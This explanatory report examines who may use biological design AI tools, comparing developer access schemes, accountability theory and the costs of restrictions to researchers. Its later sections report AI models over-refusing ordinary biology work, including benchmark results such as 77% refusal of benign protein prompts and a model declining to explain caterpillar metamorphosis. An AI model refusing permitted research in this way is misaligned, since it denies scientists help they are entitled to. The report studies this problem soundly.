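# Who May Use Biological Design AI: Outside Oversight of Access Decisions and the Limits of Developer Self-Regulation

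## Biological design tools and the decision about who may use them

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other molecules. Researchers use these tools to look for drugs, develop vaccines and study the effects of mutations. Biosecurity specialists call the tools dual-use because some of the same abilities could help a person make a toxin or a pathogen more dangerous. Developers, whether companies or university laboratories, currently make most of the decisions about who may use the most capable tools and on what terms.

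### What the tools do

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and their shape largely determines what they can do. Finding a protein's shape by experiment is slow, but AlphaFold, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the amino acid sequence alone. AlphaFold learned from the experimentally determined structures of about 200,000 proteins in a public archive, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a technical assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on protein structure prediction and computational protein design.

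RFdiffusion designs new proteins. A user specifies what a protein should do, such as bind to a given target, and the model generates a structure to fit. Evo 2 works at the level of genomes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the model learned from about nine trillion DNA base pairs (the letters of the genetic code) from all domains of life, and that it can generate sequences on the scale of millions of letters.

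General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude can also answer biology questions, but they come from a very different industry. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, cost about US$10,000 for four weeks on eight graphics processors. GPT-4, then the most capable language model, reportedly cost about US$63 million. These figures are three years old, and training on nine trillion base pairs is a far bigger job than training RoseTTAFold was, but the gap still matters for oversight. A government can monitor general-purpose models by watching the few companies that can afford the chips. That approach could miss a model like RoseTTAFold, which took at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set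 the threshold at which developers of biological models had to report to the government at 10²³ operations, about 270 times as many.

Low training costs also allow many developers to build these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Almost as many were released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. A large share come from academic groups and start-ups, which often have nobody whose job is to vet users.

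Developers train general-purpose models to decline certain requests. When this works, it is because users have to put what they want into words. A protein or genome model mostly takes in a sequence or structure and returns another. The input doesn't include a purpose, and the model has no representation of intent, so it cannot refuse a request based on what the user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that the burden of safety shifts outside the model, to the choice of training data, the screening of outputs, and control over access, which they consider the most consequential of the three.

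People are starting to use general-purpose AI models together with biological design tools. Many of these tools require expertise, since a user has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, run it from a command line and interpret the output. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, warns that agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and operate other software by themselves, could take over much of that work. A tool that was fairly safe because it was hard to use may then become less safe.

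### What a developer can release

A developer can release some, all or none of a model's parts. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguishes the code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers learned in training). A developer can also keep all three and offer hosted access, where users send queries through a website or a programming interface (API).

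| What the developer provides | What the recipient can do | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | Judge the method; train a model on other data | The trained model and any private data |
| Code and training data | Rebuild an equivalent model, given skill and enough computing power | Little, unless training costs more than most people can pay |
| Code and weights | Run, alter, retrain and pass on the full model; remove built-in safeguards | Whatever a licence can enforce |
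| Hosted access | Query the model and, on some services, train it further | The weights, the safeguards, the usage records and the power to cut a user off |

Developers can combine hosted access with downloadable weights. Anyone may query AlphaFold 3 through Google DeepMind's hosted service, while users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation may download the weights. The company that developed the protein model ESM3 hosts the full version and openly provides a smaller one for academic research.

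Open weights, meaning weights that anyone may download, are the hard case because nobody can recall them. Once strangers have copied the files, the developer can delete the original but has no list of the copies and no way to reach them. (The same is true of published code and data, although a would-be user must still pay for the training.) A host can close an account it opened by mistake, but a developer that has published weights can do nothing comparable. It also loses the safeguards that depend on running the model itself, such as monitoring and output screening. Even safeguards built in during training are not secure. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, and later research found that further training could restore some of the missing ability.

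Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, add that the damage from a bad release has no natural limit in place or time, and that open release keeps decision-makers from seeing who is using the model and for what. The analysts behind the 2025 count closely examined 57 state-of-the-art tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how freely people could get it. Chan and colleagues interpret this to mean that developers often choose the level of access by default.

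Open release is the default for good reasons. Other scientists need a model's components to check and extend published work, and Moulange and colleagues describe free access to code, data and methods as the engine of modern science. But Carter and Butchello point out that open weights are of little use to a biologist who lacks the computers or programming skill to run them, so a well-made hosted service may reach more people.

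Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee control either. Usage records help protect against misuse only if someone reviews them. The Frontier Model Forum also expects that AI agents may become able to approximate some restricted tools using published papers and open software. If this forecast is right, access restrictions will do more to delay misuse than to prevent it.

### What the tools can and cannot yet do

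How much access decisions matter depends on what a malicious user could do with the tools. A National Academies committee assessed three possibilities in 2025. It found that available tools could already design and redesign toxins, though the harm would probably stay local. Tools might model a few specific features involved in making existing pathogens more virulent, but there was too little data and the biology was too complex for them to do much more. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

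That last finding is now dated, because later in 2025 researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes of bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 proved viable in laboratory tests. The researchers used a well-known phage as their template, and a 2026 analysis found that viable designs of this kind closely resemble known sequences. A phage is also much simpler than a virus that spreads between people, which would need to replicate in a human host, transmit and evade the immune system. Chan and colleagues report that, as of September 2026, no published study had shown an AI-designed novel human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

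Turning a digital design into a physical product takes DNA, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. The National Academies found that design tools do not necessarily make this stage easier. The best experimental evidence comes from language models. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though those with access got somewhat further through them. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Some analysts think the laboratory barrier is lower than such trials suggest, and automated laboratories could lower it further.

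Nobody has run comparable trials on many of the design tools themselves. The National Academies noted a distinct lack of empirical data on their biosecurity risks, which weakens confident claims of either danger or safety. The evidence so far gives little support for restricting the typical tool, but more for caution about the few that come close to being able to design or enhance human pathogens, especially when a tool's release would be irreversible.

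### Four questions in every access decision

An access decision grants, refuses, limits or withdraws a person's or institution's use of a model. Suppose a researcher at a young gene-therapy company in Nairobi asks to use a model that redesigns adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists commonly use to carry genes into cells.

The access decision depends on the tool's risk, the user's legitimacy and the form of access. Carter and Butchello put a model of this sort at the medium level of their risk scale, since it can help a virus evade existing immunity but would be unlikely to work on other viruses. The company asking for access is new and the researcher may have few publications, while the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions. A developer that sends out the weights has to be surer of the user beforehand than one that hosts the model, because the host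 can monitor use and stop it. These factors trade off against one another, so a developer that invests in hosting can be less strict about whom it lets in.

The fourth question, which existing schemes address least, is who answers for mistakes. Kembery and colleagues break down model access by the part of the model involved, the kind of use allowed and the group that gets it. Carter and Butchello add the risk of the tool. Neither breakdown includes recourse for an applicant who is wrongly refused, or for the public if the developer lets the wrong person in. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such determinations "will ultimately depend on the good-faith judgments of those making the decisions". The law does not obviously fill the gap. Moulange and colleagues observe that virtually all open-source licences absolve the developer of liability for misuse, and Chan and colleagues find no binding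 regime for verifying how anyone controls access to models.

### External accountability and self-regulation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which one party, the actor, must explain and defend its conduct to another, the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may then face consequences. These can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can report to a parliament that has it. But Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

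Later writers on AI keep this core. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether a forum can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications of language models, lists the standards of judgement as a separate element and says that accountability fails if any element is missing.

For access to biological tools, external accountability then needs five parts:

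- a decision-maker, here the access manager, meaning whoever runs the checks and grants or refuses access;
- a body outside the decision-maker's own organisation that can question and judge it;
- information for that body, such as the reasons for refusals and records of use;
- a standard, preferably a written one, that says what a good decision looks like;
- consequences, which might include a reversed decision, a lost grant or a fine.

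Bovens allows the forum to be the actor's own superior, so a safety team that reports to its chief executive is accountable in his sense. That accountability is not external, however, and the chief executive may want more users as much as anyone.

Under self-regulation, the developer or its industry writes the rules, applies them and judges the results. Coglianese and Mendelson, in *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, treat it as one alternative to command-and-control regulation, with strengths and weaknesses that vary with the conditions. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* argues that if a problem gets solved, it is hard to see why it should matter whether a private or a public institution solved it. Developers of biological tools know their models best and can change rules quickly, whereas a national regulator would struggle to follow hundreds of small laboratories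 abroad. But Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies will govern access well by default where doing so conflicts with their duties to shareholders.

Self-regulation can look much like accountability. Publishing an access policy helps, but *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) describes transparency as passive, meaning that it lets people look without obliging anyone to explain. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is a quality of a person or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, which is an arrangement through which others can call that person or organisation to account. A conscientious laboratory can have the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism. Bovens accepts that an actor may impose the obligation to give an account on itself, so a voluntary outside audit with real consequences could qualify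 as a mechanism, but a developer that can cancel the audit when it becomes inconvenient still decides whether it is held to account.

In Bovens's sense of accountability, a forum judges conduct after the fact. That is often good enough for hosted access, because the host can still restore a wrongly refused user or shut out a dangerous one. A release of open weights cannot be undone, so an outside body could change the outcome only if it had the power to block the release beforehand.

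## The access rules developers have set for themselves

Developers of biological models have no common rules for access. Some leave certain data out of a model that anyone may download, while others review every organisation that applies. The table compares four arrangements as of early October 2026. GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos are language models with strong biology skills rather than biological design tools in the strict sense, but their developers have gone furthest in vetting users.

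| Model | What the developer withholds | Who qualifies | Who decides | Reasons or appeal | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | Weights of the larger versions; virus and toxin data from the open version | Anyone who accepts the licence, for the small version; account holders, for the hosted ones | EvolutionaryScale, the developer | No review of purpose before download, so little to appeal | None required |
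| Evo 2 | Training data on viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Everyone | The Arc Institute and its partners | No applications, so no refusals | None required |
| GPT-Rosalind | Weights; a model that answers advanced biology questions more freely | Approved organisations | OpenAI | Applicants can query a decision with OpenAI, which describes no appeal | Outsiders test some OpenAI models, but not its choice of users |
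| Claude Mythos | Weights; Anthropic's strongest biology abilities | Vetted organisations | Anthropic, through a programme built with the US government | Not set out in its announcements | The government's say over individual applicants is unclear |

### Leaving things out of an open model

EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, announced ESM3 in 2024 in several sizes. The larger versions, the biggest of which has 98 billion parameters, stay on the company's servers. The version released for download has 1.4 billion, and the company removed virus sequences and sequences linked to listed dangerous pathogens and toxins from its training data. The downloadable model is therefore weaker and contains less information about the most sensitive biology. Its licence also bars commercial use, though this protects the company's revenue more than public safety.

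The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, and its partners went further towards openness with Evo 2 in 2025. They published the code, the weights and the training data, and as a safeguard left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans). The exclusion applies to everyone, so a vaccine researcher who needs the missing ability cannot apply for an exception, but nobody is refused access for lacking a well-known employer. Since further training can restore some of that ability, the exclusion mainly hinders people who lack the data, skill or money to do the training.

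### How GPT-Rosalind's rules work

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. The model can reason about genes, proteins and drug molecules, search scientific databases and operate other biology software. OpenAI limited the first release to qualified business customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Yunyun Wang, who leads OpenAI's life sciences products, said the company limited access because it wanted as much use as possible while reducing the potential for misuse (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*).

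The application form, OpenAI's *Request access*, lists three criteria:

- The organisation does legitimate scientific research "with clear public benefit", such as biomedical science or biodefence.
- It has a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety.
- It gives access only to people with an approved need, removes that access promptly when the need ends, and protects its systems against intruders.

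The person applying must also show government identification and supply basic business information. Only the last two criteria are fairly easy for an outsider to verify. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about "clear public benefit", and an applicant rejected on that ground would struggle to show that OpenAI was wrong.

Approved users get a more capable model than OpenAI's ordinary ones, but the advantage is perhaps smaller than the vetting suggests. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares the June version of GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5, the general-purpose model it was built from. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% to GPT-5.5's 25.1% on medicinal chemistry, 21.6% to 20.4% on genomics, and 63.2% to 55.8% on practical laboratory problems. These are OpenAI's own tests, and the company has since released a newer model.

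The larger difference may be in what the model will answer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document from 3 June, OpenAI trained the model "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries" and made vetting the primary safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. But OpenAI's more widely available models have automated monitors that block unsafe answers as they are generated, and this model does not. OpenAI looks for misuse with automated classifiers, account signals and, in some cases, specialist review, and it can narrow or revoke access. A mistaken approval therefore matters more here than for an ordinary ChatGPT account, because OpenAI may notice the problem only after the model has answered.

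OpenAI also leaves part of the access decision to its customers. It approves an organisation, which must then limit the model to authorised staff with a legitimate need. This is practical, since a university or drug company knows its employees better than OpenAI does, but it also means that the quality of the checks on individual users will vary between customers.

### Who has become eligible since April

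On 29 May, OpenAI started a programme that sponsors access for outside developers of pandemic-preparedness and biosecurity tools (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, qualified applicants anywhere in the world are eligible. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software to screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. At the same time, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence. It named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, among the organisations it was working with.

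In early June OpenAI opened the main programme to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a workspace managed by OpenAI to those without a large business account. It ended the research preview on 11 September and began charging published prices on 5 October. The three criteria stayed much the same throughout, so the group of possible users grew mainly because OpenAI relaxed its location and account requirements.

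By the autumn it had also split the programme into two tiers. According to OpenAI's help page for applicants, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, the Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier, which includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to move up. This is a modest form of managed access, in which OpenAI vets users more closely for the more capable model and monitors less-vetted users more strictly.

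Academic laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead scientist under a separate plan, which does not include API access. Approval covers a particular laboratory, so an email address at the same university is not enough to gain access.

The young gene-therapy company in Nairobi could not have joined the April release. It can now apply, but it would have to show the same kind of governance and security as a multinational drug company. The academic plan would not help a university laboratory in the same city. How much this matters depends on how strictly OpenAI applies its criteria to small organisations, which the written rules do not specify.

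### What an applicant can do about a refusal

OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in their decision notice, and to contact customer support if the next step is unclear. They can reapply, though this does not guarantee approval. The help page does not describe any way to appeal to a different reviewer, inside or outside the company.

Applicants for sponsored biodefence work may learn even less. OpenAI says in *Rosalind Biodefense Program* that it receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on those it does not approve, although applicants may send a revised proposal. Grant programmes commonly withhold such feedback, and sponsored access is partly a grant. But a refusal might reflect a weak proposal, a limited budget or a safety concern, and an applicant who doesn't know which would struggle to fix the problem.

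OpenAI runs a separate scheme for organisations that want to use its mainstream models for biology. The contract terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require the customer to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", whenever it thinks this necessary for safety, security or its business. A host needs to be able to act quickly when it suspects misuse. The terms could have provided for a prompt review afterwards, but they don't include one.

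OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. Only institutions that already have a commercial service agreement with OpenAI can apply, and they must ask their account representative for an application.

### What outsiders check

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan for the June version of GPT-Rosalind. The group is internal, so its approval does not make OpenAI accountable to anyone outside the company.

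Outsiders examine some of OpenAI's work. The company has worked with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and external groups test its models before release. For example, in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio describes testing the biology safeguards of one general-purpose model after its limited release. The testers gave the model benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts to see whether it would refuse the dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones.

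Such a test gives useful evidence about a model's behaviour, but it cannot show whether OpenAI approved a careless laboratory or rejected a careful one. OpenAI's published rules for GPT-Rosalind do not provide for outside review of those decisions. Of the five parts of external accountability, the rules include only a decision-maker and a written standard.

### What Anthropic and Google offer biologists

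Anthropic sets different limits on biology work for different models. Its Fable models block professional biology and drug-development queries because of their potential for misuse, so Anthropic limits most biologists and chemists to its Opus models. It is working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models, which have the strongest biology abilities, and has enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as available to vetted organisations through verification programmes.

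Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about what an organisation must show to qualify. The government's role could make Anthropic's programme more accountable than OpenAI's if officials approve each participant, because Anthropic would not be deciding alone. Even then, a refused applicant may have no route of appeal. If officials only advised on the rules and left the decisions to Anthropic, the applicant would be no better off.

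Anthropic's support for scientists does not in itself include permission to use its restricted models. The company is offering free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists and checks that each applicant leads a research group at an academic or non-profit institution, but passing that check does not give access to Fable's biology abilities. Its AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits, but Anthropic states that these do not include access to non-public models or an exemption from its usage policy. In a related programme for rare-disease research, however, Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

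Google has set access rules separately for each tool. It gives out AlphaFold 3's weights at its own discretion to people with a non-commercial affiliation, and in 2025 it invited research organisations to apply for early access to its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses and research plans. A non-commercial affiliation is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of whether a project is safe, and requiring one excludes the Nairobi company for a reason unrelated to biosecurity.

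### What protein designers have promised one another

In March 2024 a group of protein scientists published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments*, a statement on using AI responsibly in protein design that more than 170 people eventually signed. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, to help evaluate the risks of their tools, and to report concerning practices. They also agreed to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

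The promise about DNA is the most concrete of these, because a colleague or funder could check which supplier a laboratory used. It also applies at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. But it binds only the people who signed it, not others who download their models.

The commitments do not oblige signatories to vet users, keep weights private or let an outsider review a release, and there is no penalty for breaking them. They are useful as a statement of professional norms, which can influence behaviour in a small field where people know one another's work, but they offer much less protection against someone outside the field who has downloaded a model.

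### How common safeguards are

The best available count of risky tools that are openly accessible comes from the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute. Its analysts put 13 of the 57 tools they examined closely in their highest category of concern, and eight of those 13 were fully open (the 61.5% that Chan and colleagues cite). With so few tools in the category, classifying one differently would change the figure by several percentage points, but openness would look rare only if many were classified differently.

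Safeguards of any kind seem to be uncommon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, surveyed more than 360 biological models in early 2025 and found that about 3% had any. The other 97% were not necessarily dangerous, because many predict properties of little use to an attacker. The survey may also have missed safeguards that developers had not described. Both counts predate GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos, but adding these two restricted language models would hardly change the figures for design tools.

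The most elaborate vetting therefore applies to a few language models, while most of the design tools of greatest concern to the Index's analysts are free to download. An organisation that OpenAI turns down for GPT-Rosalind can still obtain those tools. It can also install a free OpenAI plugin that connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 public databases and biology tools. Those models keep their usual restrictions on biology questions, though, and the organisation would still need the skill to use the downloaded tools well.

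## What access restrictions cost legitimate users

Access restrictions burden legitimate users in at least six ways. Researchers have measured how often language models refuse legitimate requests, but evidence on the other burdens comes mostly from interviews, complaints and a few well-known cases.

| Kind of friction | What happens to the user | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | A model or its filter declines legitimate work | Three benchmarks from 2026, all of language models |
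| Waiting for approval | A project stalls while the developer reviews an application | Little or no public data on waiting times |
| Usage caps | A hosted tool limits how much the user can run | Known limits, but no measure of the work lost |
| No fine-tuning or integration | The user cannot retrain the model or build it into other software | Follows from how hosting works; size of the loss unknown |
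| Blocked replication and peer review | Other scientists cannot check the developer's claims | A few cases, mainly AlphaFold 3 |
| Exclusion | A researcher without a well-known employer cannot qualify | Interviews and individual complaints |

Refusals mainly affect people who use language models, because protein and genome models seldom refuse requests. People who work directly with design tools are more likely to run into caps, closed weights and application forms. Both kinds of restriction can apply when a language model operates a design tool for the user. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of this arrangement, in which three of six leading language models refused every task even though the design tools were available.

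### Complaints about refusals

In July 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 posted screenshots of the model refusing to explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Derya Unutmaz, a physician, complained of "nonsense safeguards" after the model declined to answer a question about the top unanswered problems in cancer research. Anthropic acknowledged in its notice to users that the safeguards were deliberately broad and might flag safe work. In August, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

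Complaints have continued since. In September, the bede.im blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) described a researcher asking six models to report on a method for removing human DNA from patient samples, which makes it easier to sequence any microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist graded two of the open-weight models' reports above Opus 5's. One of those two reports cost five cents. This was one prompt graded by one person, but it illustrates that how much a refusal hurts a user depends on what else they can turn to. The researcher lost almost nothing here because other models answered.

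Complaints like these show that false refusals happen, but not how often, because people rarely post screenshots of a model answering normally. To measure the rate for legitimate work, researchers have to give many models the same requests.

### How often models refuse routine research

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two sets of tasks written by 14 specialists. The 61 routine tasks came from published research. In one, the agent must design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional requests that look like real research but conceal a hazard. A well-calibrated agent would complete most of the routine tasks and decline the red-team ones.

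The team ran every task three times on each of 16 configurations. Each configuration paired a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use files and other tools. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks.

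Most of the refusals came from the developer's automated filter, which can block a request before the model reasons about it. Wintermute and colleagues suspect that these filters respond more to the wording of a request than to the biology. Scientists who study dangerous organisms can hardly avoid the words that trigger the filters. The gap between routine and red-team refusals widened from biosafety level 1 to level 3 (higher levels require stricter laboratory containment), so these scientists are probably affected more than others.

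The 74% is not a rate of mistakes. The routine tasks are legitimate but not risk-free, and Wintermute and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably refuse some of them. Many also contain the kind of language that triggers filters, so they don't represent biology as a whole. The bioengineer Patrick Boyle, one of the benchmark's authors, is quoted in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* on using the models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration".

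RefusalBench gives cleaner evidence of false refusals. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts, each set describing the same sort of protein-design task for a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. The benign target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag. The borderline target comes from a more dangerous organism, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the dual-use target is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. On the benign prompts alone, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% and several other models refused none, according to a leaderboard from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the benchmark. Refusing to help with an ordinary human protein has no obvious security benefit.

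False refusals disrupt long jobs more than short ones. If a model had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing each step, it would complete a ten-step design job only about 60% of the time.

### How often models refuse harmless questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, suggests a much milder effect on legitimate users. It sorts 542 expert-written prompts into three tiers according to who should receive an answer.

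| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Almost nobody, apart from vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The team gave each prompt to 52 models ten times and measured over-refusal only on the Related Biology prompts. A prompt blocked by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a vague or generic reply counted as a refusal.

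Most models answered more than 98% of these prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's more heavily safeguarded models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and other affected Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. The refusals clustered around harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as general virology or biosafety. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode" for most general-access models.

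The models differed far more on the other 398 prompts, which they were supposed to refuse. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of them and the least cautious model only 5.6%. A malicious user can take a refused question to a more permissive model, so this gap reduces the protection a strict developer gets from restrictions that inconvenience its users.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.5 appears in all three benchmarks, and its refusal rate on legitimate requests depends heavily on the kind of request.

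| Benchmark | Legitimate requests | What GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 144 questions, mostly short and conceptual | About 2% or less |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 61 research tasks, most with data to analyse | 40% blocked by the filter, 4% declined by the model |
| RefusalBench | 47 plans for designing or studying human proteins | 58% |

Models will usually answer a student who asks how a virus enters a cell, but they may well refuse a protein engineer who wants a working plan. BioTIER mostly measures how models respond to questions like the student's. It counts refusals of its 149 dual-use prompts as correct, on the assumption that the user is an unverified member of the public. Its over-refusal score therefore doesn't count the help a vaccine researcher would lose if a model refused the same prompts.

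The figures also go out of date quickly. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first tests, and found that refusal rates on the riskier prompts had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points for three of them. All three benchmarks predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are better evidence of how refusals work than of what refusals a biologist would encounter this month.

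### Whether caution has to reduce usefulness

Across the 16 configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal, refusal rates on routine and red-team tasks had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. Developers that caught more hazards also tended to turn away more legitimate work. The 16 configurations contain only ten distinct models from four developers, and half of the configurations use Anthropic models, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated models would. Still, among the systems on sale in the first half of 2026, the more cautious ones were clearly less useful for legitimate work.

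The conflict seems to come largely from crude filtering. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting the share of benign prompts it refuses from the share of clearly dangerous prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. Claude Opus 4.7 refused nearly all of the dangerous prompts but also 77% of the benign ones, so it scored 0.23. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score of the 19 models, 0.79, although six others refused more often overall.

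Developers can also make a model refuse more risky requests without making it much worse at answering harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the riskier prompts in the first BioTIER run and 73.5% in the second, while its score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. In a later run of BioSecBench-Refusal, LatchBio found that Grok 4.6 was the only model it had tested that both refused more than half of the red-team tasks and completed more than half of the routine ones. Almost all of its refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a filter. This result is encouraging, but a model could meet both thresholds and still refuse nearly half of the legitimate work.

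Improving the filter would still not show who is asking. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public assistant should not have to meet the same standard as a platform for verified life scientists. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-Rosalind, vetting organisations first and training the model to refuse less. Some false refusals therefore result from serving unvetted users. Managed access could reduce them for users who pass the checks, but not for those who fail or never apply.

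### Caps, closed weights and blocked peer review

Developers restrict access to design tools mostly by withholding the weights and code. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that this greatly reduces a tool's usefulness. Researchers often fine-tune a model by training it further on data from their own problem, but only some hosts allow this. Without the code that runs the model, researchers also can't build it into a larger system with other software.

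AlphaFold 3 is the critics' main example. When *Nature* published the model in 2024, outside users could reach it only through Google DeepMind's website, which allowed ten submissions a day and a fixed list of small molecules. A laboratory would have needed 100 days to test a thousand molecules, and it could not have tested any that weren't on the list. A group of researchers wrote to *Nature*'s editors to object that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code. They argued that nobody could properly evaluate the company's claims, and that other scientists would waste time rebuilding the model. Researchers had already rebuilt its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, as the open-source OpenFold.

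Google DeepMind has since let non-commercial users download the weights, which resolves much of this complaint for academics. Biosecurity is often only one of several reasons for such limits, since companies also want to protect their products, but whatever the reason, the limits can keep scientists from replicating results.

Restrictions can also make it harder for the developer to publish. One group at a US national laboratory told Carter and Butchello that it had built a detailed model of how epidemics would spread in the United States, and that only federal agencies may use the model. Few journals would accept results from a model that other scientists could not examine.

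Users of models with openly available weights lose capabilities when developers leave out training data. Rivera reports that excluding virus data from the open version of ESM3 had little effect on its general performance but made it significantly worse at predicting the fitness of viruses. This is one of the few losses to users of a design tool that anyone has measured, and it affects virologists, including those who work on vaccines.

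### Researchers without a well-known institution

The main evidence on exclusion comes from the interviews behind Carter and Butchello's framework. They spoke to developers and funders in six case studies, and then to 15 people about the framework itself. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria because the usual measures of legitimacy disadvantage people at newer, poorer or less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a person rather than an automated check to assess applications. Another stressed that every legitimate user should have free or low-cost access.

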